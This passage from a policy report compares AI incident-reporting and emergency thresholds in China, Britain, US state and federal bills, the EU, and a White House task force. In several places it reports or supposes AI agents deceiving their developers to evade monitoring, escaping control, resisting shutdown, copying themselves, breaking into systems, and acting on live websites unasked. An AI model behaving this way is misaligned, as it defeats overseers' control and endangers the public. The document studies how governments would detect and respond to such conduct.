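For now, the closest thing to an AI scale is a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the guide, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), on 15 September. It covers ten categories of incident, including leaked data, cyber attacks and breaches of content rules, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide grades severity by the importance of the affected services and data, business losses and harm to society. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened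 consultation on TC260 guide*, the draft had four levels, from "general" to "particularly severe". Under the draft, a company's response team would assess an incident and then activate the matching plan.

These guidelines cover how a company handles an incident internally, and a company can follow them without anyone telling the State Council. Reporting deadlines come from separate national rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and give most network operators four hours to report the more serious incidents to the provincial cyberspace authority.

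Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see the monitoring list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. One item in a list is weak evidence for that, but they also cite an April 2025 Politburo session at which President Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. They find that China lacks a way of preventing such catastrophes. Developers must already test models before registering them with the regulator, but the tests cover 31 risks that mainly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. A February 2024 draft of the testing standard had mentioned AI that copies itself and AI that helps make biological or chemical weapons.

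Their remedy is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. They propose that the regulator register a model only if its developer has such a policy and the model has passed tests for catastrophic risks. They would also set up dedicated channels for developers to report incidents to the authorities, and have data centres watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission.

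A test result of this kind is more like a reactor reading than a death toll, because it describes the state of the system before anyone is hurt. A government could require a call when a model first passes a stated test. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, developers can only test for dangers that someone has foreseen. Voluntary policies have also had little uptake in China. Three Chinese companies each promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such a policy, but none had done so when the paper appeared.

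### Where China's security commission fits

China's nearest counterpart to a national security council is the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. It first met in 2014. Official accounts of its meetings are short. In May 2023 it called for better governance of AI security.

The 2025 emergency plan leaves decisions on the most serious emergencies to the Party's central leadership and the State Council, and does not mention the commission. The commission could easily learn of an emergency anyway, because the Premier heads the State Council and is a vice-chair of the commission. But the government has not published a threshold at which officials must notify the commission of anything, including a warning received through the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026.

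### Britain's levels of emergency

Britain used to have three numbered levels of emergency for central government: significant, serious and catastrophic. They come from the March 2010 forerunner of the Amber Book (UK government, 2010). The current Amber Book, from April 2025, instead divides responses by who runs them. The table matches the old levels to the nearest current arrangement.

| Level in 2010 | Nearest arrangement since 2025 | Who runs the response |
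|---|---|---|
| Significant (level 1) | Lead department | The department responsible for that kind of risk |
| Serious (level 2) | COBR co-ordinates | The Cabinet Office, working with the departments |
| Catastrophic (level 3) | COBR directs | The Cabinet Office, possibly with the Prime Minister as lead minister |

Local services handle everything below these levels. The Government Communication Service's *Crisis Communications Operating Model* still uses the old vocabulary, starting with "Level 1: Significant".

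The Prime Minister's Office still decides whether to activate COBR, and a hostile cause can raise the level regardless of the event's scale. For example, the UK government says that evidence of a foreign state interfering in an election could go straight to central government even if nobody has been hurt.

Officials also consider how interested Parliament, the media and the public are in an incident. This criterion makes sense for floods and strikes, because ministers will have to answer questions about them whatever the damage. It works badly for an AI incident that only a few engineers know about, because the secrecy that makes the incident dangerous also prevents public interest.

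An AI incident might also have no obvious lead department. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the health, technology and interior ministries could each claim the lead. In such cases the Cabinet Office co-ordinates the response until the Prime Minister's Office chooses a lead, but someone still has to notify the Cabinet Office first. Agencies can have discretion over this. The Food Standards Agency's *Incident Management Plan*, for example, leaves a group of the agency's own staff to decide whether and when to tell the Cabinet Office's COBR Unit.

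### COBR and the National Security Council

COBR handles acute emergencies and the National Security Council handles longer-running security questions, but ministers can make binding decisions in either, and some of the same people take part in both. The National Security Adviser may chair COBR when only officials attend, and advises the Prime Minister on civil emergencies as well as defence and intelligence. The UK government's (2025) progress report on the COVID-19 Inquiry's recommendations also described a version of the council for resilience, which makes decisions on preparing for emergencies.

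The Amber Book sets thresholds for activating COBR, but not for notifying the council. This gap would probably matter little during a fast-moving AI emergency, because the adviser and the ministers who sit on the council would hear about it through COBR. But a slower danger could reach neither body. For example, if tests showed that a new model could greatly help someone build a biological weapon, there would be no acute crisis for COBR to handle, and no published rule would put the result on the council's agenda.

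### The National Risk Register

Britain does count deaths when it plans for emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a secret assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Recent editions score the impact of each risk from 1 to 5, with a band of deaths for each score:

- minor, 1 to 8 deaths;
- limited, 9 to 40;
- moderate, 41 to 200;
- significant, 201 to 1,000;
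- catastrophic, more than 1,000.

A score depends on more than deaths. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" also means up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* puts costs at the "catastrophic" level in the tens of billions. The word "significant" could confuse officials because it is the second-highest score here but was the lowest of the old emergency levels.

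The scores describe a reasonable worst case that might happen in the next few years. For example, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a future pandemic as catastrophic and puts its likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent. No one is required to notify the Cabinet Office when an event's actual death toll passes from one band to the next.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually, and gave misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples. Under the Amber Book, the government does not assign a lead department to each chronic risk. A department that leads on an acute risk, such as terrorism, should watch how AI affects that risk, but no department is responsible for noticing an AI emergency that fits none of the acute risks.

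### A new committee, but no published plan

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the government's position the same day. Burnham is to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he reads from a letter that had arrived the day before from the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body. The Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

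The committee could decide in advance which department leads in an AI emergency and what should trigger a call to the Cabinet Office. COBR would presumably still run the response, since it has watchkeepers and experience in handling emergencies.

The British government does not appear to have published an emergency plan for AI. In 2025 an MP asked whether it would publish its plans for each potential catastrophe, and the Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare pointed to the Amber Book in reply (Oppong-Asare, *Emergencies*, 2025). The government may have a secret plan with its own triggers.

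### One attack under both systems

In a hypothetical attack, intruders use an AI model to break into the controls of a chemical plant and open a valve, releasing gas that kills two workers. That evening the police seize a laptop and find that the group can get into six more plants, all next to large towns. Chemists advise that a release at any of them could kill thousands.

| Rule | After the two deaths | After the police search the laptop |
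|---|---|---|
| China's accident grades | Ordinary; the report need go no higher than the city | Still ordinary |
| China's 2025 emergency plan | No further duty, unless officials suspect worse to come | Report immediately, whatever the grade |
| Britain's Amber Book | A local matter if it looks like an accident; central government if it looks like terrorism | COBR, almost certainly |

Chinese officials would not report the attack to Beijing on its death toll alone. China's system produces the right result only through its rule for events that could grow, and that rule, like Britain's, depends on someone judging the threat to be credible. Once the police treat the case as terrorism, officials would also stop using the accident grades, because the plan grades crimes and terrorist attacks separately.

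The countries differ most in the first few hours. A British official who only suspected an attack could cite the manual to justify calling the Cabinet Office's watchkeepers. A Chinese official with the same suspicion could cite the rule about events that could grow, but the table of numbers would put the accident in the lowest grade. It is hard to know how many officials would use the table to justify not raising the alarm.

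Neither country's general rules would require a report from the AI developer, whose logs might contain the intruders' requests for help from weeks earlier. The Chinese accident regulation requires the company where the accident happened, here the chemical plant, to report it. Britain's Amber Book gives instructions to government departments. TC260's guide does apply to AI companies in China, but its measures would suggest different grades for this incident. The developer's business losses would suggest a low grade, because its service kept running and lost no data, while the harm to society would suggest the highest.

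### Under-counting and delay

Critics argue that fixed death-toll thresholds tempt people to under-count, and China's 2007 regulation gives them good reason to worry. Under that text, a tenth death raised the maximum fine on a company responsible for an accident from ¥500,000 to ¥2 million, and the fine on a boss who had neglected safety from 40 to 60 per cent of a year's income. The tenth death also moved the investigation from the city to the province. A 2021 law increased the fines on companies, which still rise with the accident's grade.

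Some evidence indicates that officials respond to such incentives. From 2004 the central government gave each province yearly ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding them could harm officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings, which suggests officials were adjusting the figures. Yearly totals are probably easier to adjust than the toll of a single disaster, where families and reporters can count the dead themselves.

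Figures can also be unreliable without anyone being dishonest. The State Council Work Safety Committee Office's *国务院安委会办公室关于实行生产安全事故统计联网直报的紧急通知* (2015) acknowledged that accident statistics were late and inaccurate, and attributed this to the practice of passing them up level by level. From January 2016, county officials had to enter accidents directly into a national system.

Defenders of the count can point to the penalties for hiding an accident. The State Council of China set fines of ¥1 million to ¥5 million for companies that did so, and required regulators to publish telephone numbers for tip-offs and investigate the reports they received. A count can also be checked against other records. If a company reports nine deaths and a hospital has eleven bodies, someone has lied or made a mistake. An official's judgment that an event was not serious enough to pass on is much harder to prove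 wrong.

This defence is reasonable for mines and factories but weaker for AI, because a company could report the right number of deaths and deny that its system had caused them. It would help if a company still had to report an incident that killed ten people, but the fine depended on how careless the company had been rather than the number of deaths.

Discretion brought COVID-19 to British ministers' attention early, although the pandemic is the obvious British example for the usual complaint that discretion leads to delay. COBR first met about the virus on 24 January 2020, a week before Britain confirmed its first cases, whereas a threshold of fifty deaths would not have been met until mid-March. The delay came after that first meeting. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting until 2 March, and the public inquiry later called February a "lost month".

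Discretion works less well when the official with the news doesn't recognise it as serious, or would be embarrassed by it. The advice to activate COBR when in doubt doesn't help if officials don't share their doubts outside the agency. A numerical threshold is a backstop that requires even a reluctant official to call once enough people have died. China combines such a threshold with a rule for events that could grow, which is better than either alone, at least on paper. Its penalties are less well balanced, since a company that hides a near miss faces a fine of at most ¥30,000 under the 2009 measures.

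## AI laws and bills: fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Unlike Britain's crisis manual, American AI laws give a casualty figure. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and at least two federal proposals use the same figures. This threshold mainly determines which dangers an AI developer must plan for. Each law separately lists the events a developer must report, some of which need not have hurt anyone.

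### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to harm above either figure in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

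- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The largest developers must publish their methods for assessing and reducing these risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

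- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

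Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state may pass reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to.

SB 53's 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is about to open the valves at a chemical plant. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer, neither of the law's reporting deadlines applies until the gas injures someone, though most engineers would call the police anyway.

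### Where the fifty came from

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The table lists the figures in the main texts.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
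| SB 53, in its July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

No drafter appears to have explained in public why the casualty threshold was 100, or why it fell to 50. The damage threshold stayed the same when the casualty threshold halved, so the two probably don't come from a common formula. They are still of the same order of magnitude, since the US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million, which would put 50 deaths at about $650 million.

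A threshold of 50 is middling by other countries' standards. China puts an accident in its top grade at 30 deaths, while 50 would count only as "moderate" in Britain's risk register.

SB 1047, which was vetoed, differed from the law that California eventually adopted less in its figures than in its reporting rule, which had an earlier trigger and a shorter deadline. It would have given developers 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting in ways that no user had requested.

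### Reporting does not wait for fifty casualties

SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents that harm fewer than fifty people, although commentators often treat that figure as the reporting threshold. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if even one person is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. The fifty-person figure matters in the second case only because the law uses it to define a catastrophe.

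The fifty-casualty figure comes closest to being a trigger when a catastrophic risk has materialized and caused harm, but even then it is unclear whether the actual harm must reach that figure. Suppose a model helps someone make a poison that kills 40 people but could easily have killed hundreds. The company could argue that 40 deaths are too few. The state could reply that the law defines a catastrophic risk by foreseeable harm, and that these deaths resulted from such a risk.

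The bill that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 can cause the same confusion. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* that the bill uses California's two figures. Those figures don't show when a developer would have to report an incident or to whom.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, finds that the state laws and a federal draft agree on catastrophic risk but differ somewhat on critical safety incidents.

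New York's RAISE Act, like California's legislation, originally included a reporting trigger that was later removed. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

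The shortest deadline will matter most to a company that operates in all three states. From January, a developer that must tell New York about an incident within three days will gain little from California's fifteen-day deadline.

### The European Union's serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

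A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

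Each reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company has twice as long to report a death as to report stolen weights. The shorter deadline for stolen weights makes sense if the purpose is to stop an incident from growing, since a thief can go on using them.

The code's deadline for reporting cyber breaches applies even when nobody is hurt, but the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover such breaches. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding. They consider it unclear whether a developer must report a breach that causes no other damage, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

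Although its casualty level is low, the Act's definition covers only harm that an incident has led to, not harm that is forecast. It might not cover an event in which a model nearly caused a thousand deaths but the developer stopped it in time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and four others. It grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes that draft's reporting rules as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill keeps California's two figures and its four kinds of incident, but it counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The only kind that still requires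 harm is harm from a catastrophic risk.

The developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. It could not delay the report by investigating until it was certain.

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. This would close the gap in California's law, because the agent at the chemical plant would count as an incident before it opened a valve. But the developer could meet that deadline by calling a local police department and still wait until the third day to tell Commerce. The bill does not require the police to pass the report on.

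Once Commerce received a report, the Under Secretary would have to review it, with no deadline, and could share it only with people who had a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Starting in January 2028, the President would receive an annual report containing only anonymous totals and summaries. An incident in January could take almost a year to appear in that report, and the company would not be named. The bill does not mention the National Security Council.

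Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that was present or impending. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment, and the order would last up to 45 days. The commerce and judiciary committees in each chamber of Congress would have to receive a copy within three days, but the committees responsible for intelligence, the armed forces and homeland security would not.

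The same section would make such orders the only way any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President would therefore depend on Commerce to act, but Commerce would have no duty to tell the White House about the danger.

The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. These assessments are the bill's closest equivalent to the independent sensors used in missile warning, but they would cover only a few companies.

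The bill defines a frontier model as California does, by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would not have to report incidents involving it.

The July version would also have prevented states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

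Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new bill. The reporting terms described here date from July, and the revision may have changed them.

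### Three other bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. It relies on what a model can do or has tried to do. The Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* lists the reportable events:

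- a model tries to evade human oversight or resists being shut down;
- someone steals a model's weights or gains access without permission;
- a model has abilities that could enable cyber attacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence emerges that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own;
- a model poses other risks, such as chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

None of these requires an injury, and some could be discovered in a laboratory test. The Commerce Department would decide which models the rules covered, based on the models' abilities. Developers would have to report to Commerce within seven days of discovery, but could submit an incomplete report and add to it later.

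Moran's bill also has the clearest rule for escalating reports. In the most serious cases, such as when there is evidence that a model can improve itself or seriously endanger the public, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. The department could also share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement where appropriate. Moran's summary of the bill does not include a duty to tell the White House.

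Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes mandatory incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not specify what would trigger a report or when it would be due. The outline had become a discussion draft by 4 December.

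That draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, according to Hashim and colleagues. An evaluator who saw a dangerous result could tell the government directly, so officials would rely less on the company to report it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, while the emergency powers would start almost at once. The government would therefore have those powers before it had the evaluators who might tell it when to use them.

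Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing gives the government information before release, but incident reports are still needed because a model can cause trouble inside its developer's own network or develop problems after approval.

Congress has not passed any of these bills. None of the eleven covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on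 3 January 2027.

### Who would hear first

The table compares the reporting rules.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Clock | First recipient | Duty to tell the White House or its council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes for three; no for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if imminent | None; the state may tell the federal government |
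| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | Mostly | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None known |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | Mostly | 72 hours | State authorities | None known |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Yes in the Act; the code adds cyber breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | Not applicable; no duty to tell national leaders |
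| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes for one; no for three | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce; law enforcement if imminent | Only a yearly summary to the President |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous abilities or behaviour, or a security breach | No | 7 days, then 48 hours to Congress for the gravest cases | Commerce | None in the sponsor's summary |
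| SAFE AI Act | Not given in the announcement | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Even the shortest of these deadlines is longer than the reactor operator's one hour. An AI developer has no written readings to go by and may need a day or more to learn what its agent did. That is a reason to allow time for a full report, but the developer could first call to say that something is wrong and that it doesn't yet know how serious the problem is.

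The next table compares four of the rules by applying them to hypothetical events, assuming that each rule covers the model involved.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | 72 hours | 7 days | 5 days |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and seriously injures a technician | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
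| A model helps a user make a poison that kills 40 people | Arguable | Arguable | 7 days | 10 days |
| A test finds that a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon | No incident report | No incident report | 7 days | No incident report |

Developers would also describe some dangerous abilities in their routine risk reports. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries could inform a council about a gradual trend but would be far too slow for an emergency.

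### For and against a number

With a numerical threshold, companies know what they have to prepare for. SB 1047 set no number for "mass casualties", so a developer might have learned only in court, after a disaster, whether 30 deaths qualified. A threshold also limits the law to the dangers that most concern a national government. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and some will be hurt in accidents that a local court or an ordinary regulator can handle. Because California, New York and Illinois have settled on the same figure, a company can use one risk assessment for all three.

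These arguments support putting a number in the definition of a catastrophic risk, but they are a much weaker case for waiting until people are hurt before requiring a report. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident by 30 November 2026. The breakouts showed that developers' controls could fail, even if, as a defender of those laws could argue, none had done enough harm to deserve a report. The state laws largely let companies decide whether to tell officials about them.

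The advocacy group ARI makes a broader criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which calls the law a first step but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". A report sent privately to a state agency does not by itself make anyone fix the problem. But even a private report would leave a security council better informed if somebody passed it on.

The figure is also weak as a definition of risk because the harm must come from "a single incident". If the same faulty agent disrupted ten hospitals over a month and six people died in each, the total would be 60, but a company could describe the deaths as ten separate incidents. The AI laws could instead add together incidents that share a cause, as the EU's rules for banks do.

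The definitions also don't state how likely a catastrophe must be. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and two reasonable engineers could disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of a thousand deaths is material. The definitions also put everything above the threshold in one category, from a factory explosion that injures 51 people to a pandemic. They are good enough for deciding which companies need a safety plan, but a duty officer deciding whether to wake the national security adviser needs finer distinctions.

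Triggers that require no harm also have drawbacks. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so a strict reading would require a developer to report an agent that left its test environment for a minute and did nothing, while a loose reading would let a company leave out almost any incident it had managed to stop. In a statement that the Office of Congresswoman Trahan released with the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, described a real breakout as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", though the bill would keep the company's report confidential.

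A security council can't take in as many minor reports as a regulator, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for telling the regulator and a higher one for telling the council. Moran's bill comes closest, with one list for Commerce and a shorter one for congressional leaders. Adding the national security adviser to the recipients would be a small change, but the developer and Commerce could still take a combined nine days to notify the adviser.

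## The White House process for AI incidents

In October 2026, while Congress was still debating who should receive reports of AI incidents, a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. A month later it reportedly advised federal agencies to treat companies that did so more leniently. The government does not appear to have published a severity level, a casualty figure or any other rule for telling the President or the National Security Council about an AI incident.

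### The executive order and the accord

The White House unveiled an executive order on AI and an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the term now appears in the names of several federal bodies and documents.

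President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It isn't legally binding, so a company that signed it and then hid an incident would break a promise but not necessarily a law. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that the accord endorses independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats.

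*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government is carrying out the accord with six leading developers and may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a similar body, which writes rules and fines its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could probably agree on a definition of an incident faster than Congress, but it would add a step to the notification chain if companies reported to it first.

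The government also tests some models before their release. This testing is voluntary and follows *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June. The National Security Agency (NSA) carries out the tests with a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The tests give officials some evidence of their own about what a model can do.

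### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its other head. Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, are vice-chairs. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

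The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which by a simple count ends on 12 February 2027. Stan describes how the force divided up the work:

- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.
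- Michael is building a system through which AI companies can give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems.
- The President's science advisers are to write a report on AI risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability".

The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

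Published accounts of the force leave its relationship with the National Security Council unclear. It might report to the council, send papers through the National Security Adviser or work separately. Some people are involved in both, since Vance and Bessent are members of the council and the Director of National Intelligence normally advises it. Clayton also oversees the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence, and could use it to tell the President about an AI incident without going through the council's staff.

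These connections would probably work well in a crisis that built up over several days, but they are less help to a Situation Room duty officer who hears at 3 a.m. that an AI agent has taken over a company's servers. No published rule sets out whether that officer should call Clayton, Michael or the National Security Adviser first.

### From a demand to an inducement

The force made its demand on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a live government website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, describes a statement that disclosing and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The force's leaders added that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

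The statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement. A task force can't create a legal duty for private companies without a law that authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers share the results of safety tests. The administration could try to use that act again or put reporting duties into its contracts with AI companies.

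The demand also left out most of what a working threshold needs. Companies had to report "immediately", but the published accounts don't specify a measure or level of harm, how sure a company must be, or who at the company must decide. One developer could report every time an agent left its test environment, while another reported only successful break-ins, and both could claim to have complied.

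At that time the administration was also embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Liability gave companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also to keep quiet about any that occurred.

According to Emergent, the force changed its approach in mid-November. At a closed meeting, officials advised agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. The limits would last 12 months and might be extended. The officials reasoned that existing standards for regulatory action could be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing information.

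This account warrants caution because it relies on one unnamed official and places the meeting both on a Thursday and on 14 November, which was a Saturday. It also describes the reports as voluntary, although the force had called them an obligation five weeks earlier. Both descriptions could be true if companies must report but receive some protection when they do. The force does not appear to have said whether the October demand still stands.

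Even if the account is right, the protection would be limited. Federal agencies could promise not to fine a company, but they couldn't stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from investigating. Ferguson's position is also awkward, because he helps lead the force that wants the reports and chairs the FTC, which had signalled it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety. A company's lawyers would want to know whether information given to the force could reach FTC investigators.

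### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards institute, which includes CAISSI), NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal guidance so far on what to do when an AI agent misbehaves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that deploy them may also find it useful.

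It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may exist to limit the agent's task or to keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

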